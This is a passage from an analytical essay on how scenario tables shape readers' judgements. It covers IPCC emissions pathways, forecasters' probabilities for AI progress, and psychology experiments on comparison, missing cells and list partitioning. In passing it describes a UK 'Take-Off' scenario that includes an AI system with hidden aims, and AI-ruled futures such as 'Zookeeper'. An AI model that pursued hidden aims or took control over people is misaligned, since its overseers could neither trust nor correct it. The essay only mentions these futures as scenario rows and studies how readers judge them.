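| **SSP4: Inequality** | Easier | Harder | Effective for a political and business elite, but not for everyone else |
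| **SSP5: Fossil-fuelled development** | Harder | Easier | Increasingly effective, and focused on competitive markets |

Government partly explains a pathway's position. In SSP3, nationalism makes it hard for countries to cooperate on emissions, and some regions become more authoritarian. In SSP4, a well-connected elite can organise a switch to clean energy while poor people lack the means to protect themselves from floods and heat. The table records how well institutions work and for whom, but not whether people can leave or see who holds power.

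Climate modellers combine a pathway with a level of warming pressure in 2100. SSP5-8.5, for example, pairs the fossil-fuelled pathway with 8.5 watts per square metre. When modellers prepared the newest set of scenarios, they found that SSP3 and SSP5 could lead to similarly high emissions despite having very different governments. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses SSP3 for a future in which emissions stay high. It uses SSP5 for one in which they fall steeply after mid-century, because SSP5's strong international institutions could organise the change. A table that listed only emissions in 2050 would show two nearly identical rows and omit the reason they later diverge.

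### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

SSP5-8.5 succeeded RCP8.5, one of four Representative Concentration Pathways that climate modellers began using around 2011, before the SSP stories were ready. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* traces the use of both generations of scenarios through the IPCC's last two assessment reports.

Three of the four concentration pathways came from model runs with some climate policy. Only RCP8.5 came from a run without any, so it was the obvious choice for researchers comparing action with inaction. But RCP8.5 was near the top of the range for scenarios without climate policy, above about nine in ten of them. No pathway came from a more moderate run without policy. A reader could therefore mistake a high-end version of inaction for the typical one, even though nobody had claimed that it was likely.

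In a 2020 *Nature* comment, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised studies and news reports that called RCP8.5 "business as usual". They wrote that reaching it would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, and that policies then in place pointed to roughly 3°C of warming rather than the nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They wanted more realistic baselines, partly because a baseline that is too high makes the Paris climate goals look harder to reach than they are and may encourage people to give up. They still wanted researchers to study extreme outcomes.

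Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that RCP8.5 was still useful for planning up to 2050. It had matched actual cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1 per cent, closer than any other pathway. The next closest was RCP2.6, the lowest of the four, which was about 7 per cent too low. Because the two closest pathways were the highest and the lowest, fifteen years of data can hardly show which pathway the world will follow to 2100. Schwalm and colleagues also argued that RCP8.5 fit projections to mid-century, but Hausfather and Peters answered that this fit depended on doubtful estimates of future land-use emissions.

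A different defence is that planners need to know about bad outcomes even if they are unlikely. Nuclear engineers design for rare earthquakes, and a city may want to know what 5°C of warming would do to its drains. This is a good reason to keep an extreme row in the table, but it is also a reason to label the row as extreme, as Hausfather and Peters wanted.

### What the newest climate set does

Van Vuuren and colleagues set out seven scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which will inform the IPCC's seventh assessment report. They write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. In their new High scenario, emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's and warming reaches almost 3.5°C. The scenario assumes that governments abandon climate policies and that clean technology develops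 slowly, and they reject the label "business-as-usual" for it. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modellers, adds that warming could still exceed 4°C because the climate's response is uncertain.

The set still has no probabilities. Other researchers have published probabilistic projections of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say that the methods depend on subjective judgements that the field doesn't widely share. They also don't call the Medium scenario, which extends current policies, the most likely one. But they expect people to consider the High and Very Low scenarios less likely than those in between, because both push assumptions to the edge of what is plausible. Even without percentages, this ordinal comparison is enough to stop a reader from treating all seven rows as equally likely.

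The paper defines a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so deciding that SSP5-8.5 no longer qualifies is a probability judgement about social choices. The judgement is yes-or-no, and the paper doesn't state its threshold, whereas Bart gave his as 0.01 per cent. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, objects that the modellers chose the "highest plausible" future without formally assessing plausibility. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that plausibility is subjective. They also judge it on the assumption that climate change does no damage to society, which is hardest to accept in the High scenario, where the warming is greatest. They make this assumption because other researchers use the results to estimate damage and would otherwise count it twice.

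The decision to drop the old scenario caused a political row. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) quote a post in which President Donald Trump claimed that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". New evidence can make a scenario implausible without showing that the people who wrote it were mistaken. But people who had heard for years that RCP8.5 was the expected future had some reason to think a forecast had failed.

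### Probabilities for AI scenarios

AI scenario writers mostly follow the IPCC's example and leave out likelihoods, including the Centre for Future Generations, Aaronson and Barak, and the UK's Government Office for Science. The Office chose its futures for testing policies, and an official may want to know if a policy fails in some future, even an improbable one. But if a retraining scheme fails only in the Take-Off scenario, the official still has to decide whether fixing it is worth the money, and that depends on how likely Take-Off is.

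Equal weighting is no more helpful here than it was for the IPCC families. The Office sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Take-Off is the only scenario in its trajectory, so weighting the scenarios equally gives it a probability of 20 per cent, while weighting the trajectories equally gives it 33 per cent.

The argument about choice is probably stronger for AI than for climate. Emissions depend on the decisions of billions of people, and many of their differences cancel out. The Centre's Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios depend heavily on what two governments and a few companies do, so a single decision could change the outcome. This makes it hard to give one probability for "arms race". It is much less hard to estimate how fast AI will improve and then ask what would follow at each speed.

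The Forecasting Research Institute describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asks people which description the world will match most closely. In its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave 47 per cent to moderate progress and 14 per cent to rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that slow progress received 39 per cent from economists, 38 from AI experts, 45 from superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 41 from the public. A reader who weighted the three descriptions equally would give rapid progress 33 per cent, more than twice the economists' figure.

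These numbers depend on the phrase "most closely". A world in which AI barely improves would count as slow progress because that is the nearest description, even though it is an ambitious one that includes AI doing half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that even this slowest option assumes large advances. The software part looks less ambitious now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of the year an AI model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours for one model in May, while the survey was still open.

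The institute misreported an earlier figure from its expert panel as a probability. It said the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what *share of the panel* would choose "rapid" in 2030, as the blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 per cent if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5 per cent, more than double the probability she gives to rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid.

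The institute's percentages can't be carried over to another grid's rows. In the institute's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both physical and cognitive tasks, while the top of the UK capability scale covers only cognitive abilities. Take-Off also includes an AI system with hidden aims. Because of these differences, the 14 per cent chance of rapid progress can't be used as the probability of Take-Off.

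The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept their scenarios separate from their probabilities. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, then asked workshop participants to forecast specific questions about risk and policy. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned that the results had low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information could easily change them.

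### What a probability of rapid progress leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's three descriptions differ in what AI can do and don't cover who governs, which the institute asks about separately. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040, but gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian if progress is rapid. The same experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

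These forecasts about government cover only part of the four governance questions. A count of authoritarian states depends on how an index classifies each country, so it could stay at two while elected governments in the other eight came to depend less on their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, covers disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction under slow and rapid progress. Growth is relevant to material provision, but a forecast of 5 per cent growth in rich countries doesn't show who would receive the money or who could cut it off. None of these published results covers whether people could leave an AI's rule or would know they were living under it.

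Agreement on the speed of progress might not resolve much of the disagreement among experts. In the working paper behind the economic forecasts, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The second accounted for most of the disagreement. Two experts can therefore assign the rapid row the same 14 per cent probability and still fill in its cells differently.

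## What experiments show about readers of scenarios and tables

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people read comparison tables and lists of possible causes. Management researchers have tested how planning scenarios affect the people who use them. Most participants were students, and most tasks involved ordinary subjects such as job applicants, CD players and cars that won't start. None of the experiments below used AI futures. Some of the tasks are so similar to reading a grid that their results probably apply to AI scenario grids, but the results of others apply only if people judge imagined worlds much as they judge things they could buy.

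### Columns with an entry for both options

Two rows of a grid may share only a few filled columns. In the coded grid of Tegmark's futures, Egalitarian Utopia and 1984 both have an entry for who governs. Only Egalitarian Utopia has one for material provision, and only 1984 has entries for exit and for visible power.

Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare two students' prospects of getting good college grades. Both students had a score on one measure, such as English skills. Each also had a score on a measure that the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for Student A and the need to achieve success for Student B. People gave a measure more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did.

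A hypothetical example shows how this can change a choice. Suppose all three measures predict grades equally well, each has an average of 50, and a sensible reader treats a missing score as average.

| | English | Quantitative aptitude | Need to achieve | Total with equal weights | Total if English counts 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student A** | 60 | 54 | Missing | 164 | 194 |
| **Student B** | 50 | Missing | 66 | 166 | 191 |

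Student B has slightly better prospects, but someone who gives English too much weight will pick Student A.

Slovic and MacPhillamy ran five experiments and could not get rid of the effect. It persisted when they cautioned people against it, when they showed people the correct answers and rewarded accuracy, and when the measures had the same average and spread. The likely reason is that comparing two English scores takes less effort than comparing an aptitude score with an ambition score.

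In 2000, the consumer researchers Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson found the same tendency in people choosing between products with missing information. Their participants also tended to interpret a missing value in favour of the product that was ahead on the shared attribute. This second result matters more for grids, because readers who see a code such as "not stated" learn why a cell has no answer but can still supply one themselves. For example, someone who likes Egalitarian Utopia because humans govern it may assume that people can leave.

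In the pair above, the shared column has "humans" for one future and "a human-led state" for the other. A reader who relied on that column would think the two futures were more alike than their stories show. Whether readers do this is conjecture, because judgements about the students in the experiment could be checked against their grades, while a preference between futures can't be checked that way. But the warnings failed, which suggests that a note under the table would not help much. Writing out the completions would probably work better, since each completed row has an entry in every column.

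Johnson's *Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives* describes two ways people choose between options that share no attributes. They can compare the options on something more abstract, such as how much they need each one, or form an overall impression of each and compare those. Readers who compare Zookeeper with Conquerors, whose four cells are all "not applicable", may likewise judge which future feels worse.

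### Side by side or one at a time

Readers of a grid see its futures together, while someone who hears about a single future on the news judges it alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that this difference can reverse a preference. He asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY and to state the salary they would pay. Some students saw two candidates, and others saw only one of the two.

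| Candidate | Average offer when students saw both | Average offer when students saw only this one |
|---|---|---|
| **70 KY programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5** | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| **10 KY programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5** | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average but had little idea whether ten KY programs was a lot. Those who saw one candidate therefore relied on grades, while those who saw both could tell that one had seven times the other's experience. The preference for the more experienced candidate in the first column is statistically weak (*p* = 0.1), but the reversal between the columns is not.

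*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews similar results, including a study by Lowenthal about two candidates for Congress. One would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who compared the two voted for the first, but the second got better ratings when people judged the candidates separately.

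Seeing options side by side can also correct a plain mistake. In a study by Hsee (1998), people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more highly than other people valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The second set includes everything in the first, so it cannot be worth less to someone who can throw the broken pieces away. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

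Readers who see only one AI scenario can easily judge "the AI keeps people in cages", but "the public gets systems six months behind the best ones" is much harder to judge, because few readers know whether six months is a long time. If Hsee's explanation applies to AI futures, a grid will give facts like the second one more influence. This supports the claim that readers notice things in tables that they miss in prose.

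Readers don't necessarily judge better with a grid. People will live in only one future, without the others to compare it with. A six-month delay may look important next to an 18-month delay but make little difference to anyone's life. The experiments don't settle whether grids improve judgment, because participants never worked with the programmers or used the plates they evaluated.

### Knowing the ends of a scale

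The reversal disappeared when Hsee told people what range of values to expect. He asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One had better sound (0.003 per cent distortion, against 0.01 per cent for the other) but held 5 discs instead of 20. He told half of the students that distortion usually ranges from 0.002 per cent (best) to 0.012 per cent (worst).

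| What students knew and saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| **No range, both machines** | $228 | $204 |
| **No range, one machine** | $212 | $256 |
| **Range given, both machines** | $222 | $186 |
| **Range given, one machine** | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw one machine without being given the range had to judge it mainly by its capacity. Those given the range could tell that 0.01 per cent was poor, and they preferred the machine with better sound whether they saw the machines separately or together.

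In another study in the review, 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score on an unfamiliar test. Each student saw only one score.

| What students knew about the test | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only that higher is better** | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| **The average is 1,250** | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
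| **Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400** | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Both results are relevant to scored grids. The UK's Government Office for Science describes the two ends of each axis, so a reader who sees a 2 for security has some idea what it means. If a grid gave only the number, its readers would be like the students in the first row, who hardly distinguished the worst score from the best.

Knowing a scale's range can also mislead readers. In the last row, the applicant's score of 1,100 never changes, but her rating falls from 5.1 to 3.0 once students know that nobody scores lower. In a UK future with a 1 for adoption, people still use AI regularly, but readers who know that 1 is the lowest score and have forgotten its description may picture a world that hardly uses AI. According to Hsee and colleagues, Beattie and Baron found that changing the range affects only judgements of unfamiliar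 things. AI futures are unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so this effect probably does apply to them.

The format of the entries matters too. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, ran two online experiments with 954 adults on context effects, in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. These effects depended partly on whether the attributes had values in comparable formats, which influences where people direct their attention. The UK grid uses the same five numbers in all six columns, which may encourage readers to trade a point of security for a point of capability, even if they don't believe the points are equal. The experiments did not test grids of this kind.

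### Rows that nobody misses

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams with a branch for each kind of failure a system can have. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their full tree for a car that won't start had seven branches, including the fuel system, the ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the branches.

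Other participants did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. Breakdowns that belonged to those branches should have gone into "all other problems". Students with the full tree put about 8 of the 100 breakdowns there. Students with one of the shortened trees should have put about 47 there, but they put 14. Experienced mechanics did better but still raised the category's share by only about half as much as they should have.

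The list of AI futures that Pat Gray read on air in 2026 no longer included any future in which people prevent superintelligence. His listeners were in a similar position to the students who saw the shortened tree, but had no "other" category to remind them that something might be missing. The mechanics had years of practice with cars and could have checked their estimates against a garage's records. People who read about AI futures have neither advantage, so they are probably no better than the mechanics at noticing what a list leaves out.

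Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations, and each would call for a different remedy:

- **Availability:** people don't think of the missing causes. A grid's maker could name some of the futures that the grid omits.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure which causes belong in which branch, so they may put a missing cause under a branch they can see. Sharper definitions of the rows would help.
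- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The maker could state that the list is incomplete.

Tegmark told his readers that his list was incomplete, but this addresses only credibility. A row labelled "other futures" helps little with any of the three, judging by the students and mechanics, who were shown such a category.

### Splitting one row into two

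Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the tree split it into two. So asking readers for probabilities, as Bart did with his list, may not fully correct for how finely a list is divided.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offer an explanation. They think that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. The answers therefore drift towards equal shares. A simple formula can illustrate this:

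*p* = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)*s*

Here *n* is the number of categories on the list, *s* is the probability that the reader would give on the evidence alone, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reader tends towards giving every category an equal share. Suppose a reader would give the UK's Take-Off scenario a probability of 10 per cent on the evidence alone, and λ is 0.4. Take-Off is the only scenario in its trajectory, so it describes the same future whichever list the reader sees.

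| What the reader divides 100 per cent among | Equal share | Probability given to Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| **Take-Off and everything else** | 50% | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26% |
| **The three trajectories** | 33.3% | 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.6 × 10 = 19% |
| **The five scenarios** | 20% | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14% |

The value of λ here is invented, and readers of AI scenarios could have a much smaller one. But with any λ above zero, the list affects the answer, and no list is neutral. Even asking about one future at a time pulls the answer towards 50 per cent.

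Wording alone can change people's probability estimates. Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that people answer differently when they estimate the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week and the chance that the hottest day next week will be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two outcomes and the second suggests seven. In their first study, of 94 participants, 49 per cent of answers to the second type of question were exactly the equal share, compared with 19 per cent for the first type. The effect remained when people had some information. After people had read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter, the median estimate of the applicant's chances was 40 per cent with one wording and 23 per cent with the other.

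Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed the results for probability judgements, though the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the fourth study, in which people chose whether to take a bet. In the original, 23 per cent took the bet when the wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 11 per cent for the other wording. Splitting a row may therefore change the probabilities readers state more than their decisions.

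Letting people give a range, such as 10 to 30 per cent, doesn't avoid the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the lower and upper ends of people's ranges also depended on the number of categories. A better precaution is to ask two separate groups about the same futures, giving one a short list and the other a long one. A large gap between their answers would show how much the length of the list affects them.

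### Detail that makes a story seem likelier

A storyteller adds events to one row of a table, whereas splitting a future adds rows. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) studied how adding events affects probability estimates, using 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability.

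An invasion and a diplomatic break together can't be more likely than the break alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which the break happens. Tversky and Kahneman called the error of judging the combination more likely the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the break a cause, which makes it easier to imagine, but adding an event can never make the whole story more likely.

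The same arithmetic applies to cells. If a row has nine answers and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all nine hold is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. An incomplete row allows more outcomes. The Enslaved God row can be completed in eight ways, so each completion is on average one eighth as likely as the row itself. Yet a row with an answer in every cell may look better supported than one with several cells marked "not stated".

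It is unclear how much a grid encourages this error. In the Istanbul experiment, the added detail worked as a cause, and grid cells leave out most causes. The Centre for Future Generations' story in which an arms race leads to an invasion of Taiwan has the same structure as the Polish example, but its nine yes-or-no answers do not, so a table might be less misleading than a narrative in this respect.

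### Planners before and after scenarios

In 1993, Schoemaker suggested that planners could use the conjunction fallacy to partly offset overconfidence. People are often overconfident, so a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains next year's profit is usually too narrow. A detailed story about a price war makes low profits seem likelier than they are, which leads the manager to widen the range.

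His experiments fitted this idea. MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares after using scenarios. But there was no control group, so some of the widening could have come from thinking about the question twice. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found the opposite. Their psychology students forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. Familiarity with the subject may also explain the difference, since Schoemaker's students picked issues they already knew. Forecasting AI futures is more like Kuhn and Sniezek's task.

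Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied professional planners instead of students. In three workshops at American transport agencies, executives, officials and other experts assessed investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert recommended for or against every investment and stated their confidence three times: before seeing any scenario, after spending the morning on one, and after hearing how groups with other scenarios had judged the same investments.

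| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| **Investments assessed** | 16 | 15 |
| **Judgements compared before and after** | 343 | 285 |
| **Judgements that changed** | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| **Confidence before** | 46% "highly certain" | Average of 0.811 |
| **Confidence after** | 46% "highly certain" | Average of 0.814 |

Working with several scenarios changed most judgements but not the experts' overall confidence. They may have become surer about some investments and less sure about others. At the state department, recommendations in favour fell from 274 to 249 of the 343.

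The 343 judgements behind these figures may have come from as few as 22 experts, since an expert at the state department could contribute up to 16, and one person's answers are probably related. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, because the agencies wanted to use the results in their planning. Experts might have changed some answers after a day of discussion even without scenarios.

The evidence about single scenarios is stronger because the researchers assigned experts to them at random, within each type of organisation. Experts tended to think better of an investment if it was useful in their scenario and worse of it if it was not. How much their opinions changed depended on how confident they had been beforehand. After the session on all the scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible ways of making certain investments. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*,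 an *MIT Sloan Management Review* article for managers about this work, calls evidence of effects on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent", so conclusions about those effects depend largely on these results.

The effect of a single scenario is a reason to choose a table's rows carefully. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. If its officials responded as the transport experts did, a plan that suits advanced AI would have gained support partly because nobody considered it in Slow Burn, one of the scenarios left out. The comparison is limited because the experts read a brochure, watched a video and argued for hours about their scenario, whereas someone may spend only a few minutes on a table.

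### A test with AI futures

None of the experiments above gave one group stories about the future and another group the same stories with a table. Testing the claim about false equivalence requires that comparison. A researcher could run it with Egalitarian Utopia and Zookeeper, which both have a "yes" for material provision.

All participants would read both stories under titles such as "Future 1", so that words like "utopia" could not influence them. The stories would state that the income is an entitlement and that the zookeeper could stop the food. The researcher would then randomly assign participants to three groups and let them keep the stories.

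| Group | Additional material |
|---|---|
| **Stories only** | None |
| **Coarse table** | Both futures have "yes" for material provision |
| **Exact table** | One future has "yes, by entitlement" and the other "yes, at the supplier's will" |

Everyone would be asked in which future people have the more secure living, or whether it is about the same. If tables make different futures look equivalent, "about the same" should be a more common answer with the coarse table than with the stories only. If tables show differences that readers miss in prose, that answer should be least common with the exact table. Both could happen, which would mean that a grid's effect depends on the values in it, not on the table format.

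The test would need several pairs of futures, including one where "about the same" is a fair answer. Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper would work, since the AI in either future could cut off the supply. Without such a pair, a table that made people see differences between any two futures would appear to improve their judgement. Some participants should also see the table one row at a time, to separate the effect of the entries from the effect of viewing futures side by side.

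The researcher would need about 390 people in each of the three groups, or 1,170 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in "about the same" answers from 50 to 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That total is about twice the size of Ding and Feldman's sample.

A second task could test how readers handle missing answers. The researcher would ask participants whether people can leave Egalitarian Utopia, which its story doesn't specify. Some participants would see a table with "not stated" in that cell, and others would see a blank. Comparing the share of each group that answers "yes" or "no" anyway would show whether "not stated" works better than a blank. If Kivetz and Simonson's finding extends to futures, the participants who answer "yes" will mostly be those who already preferred that future.
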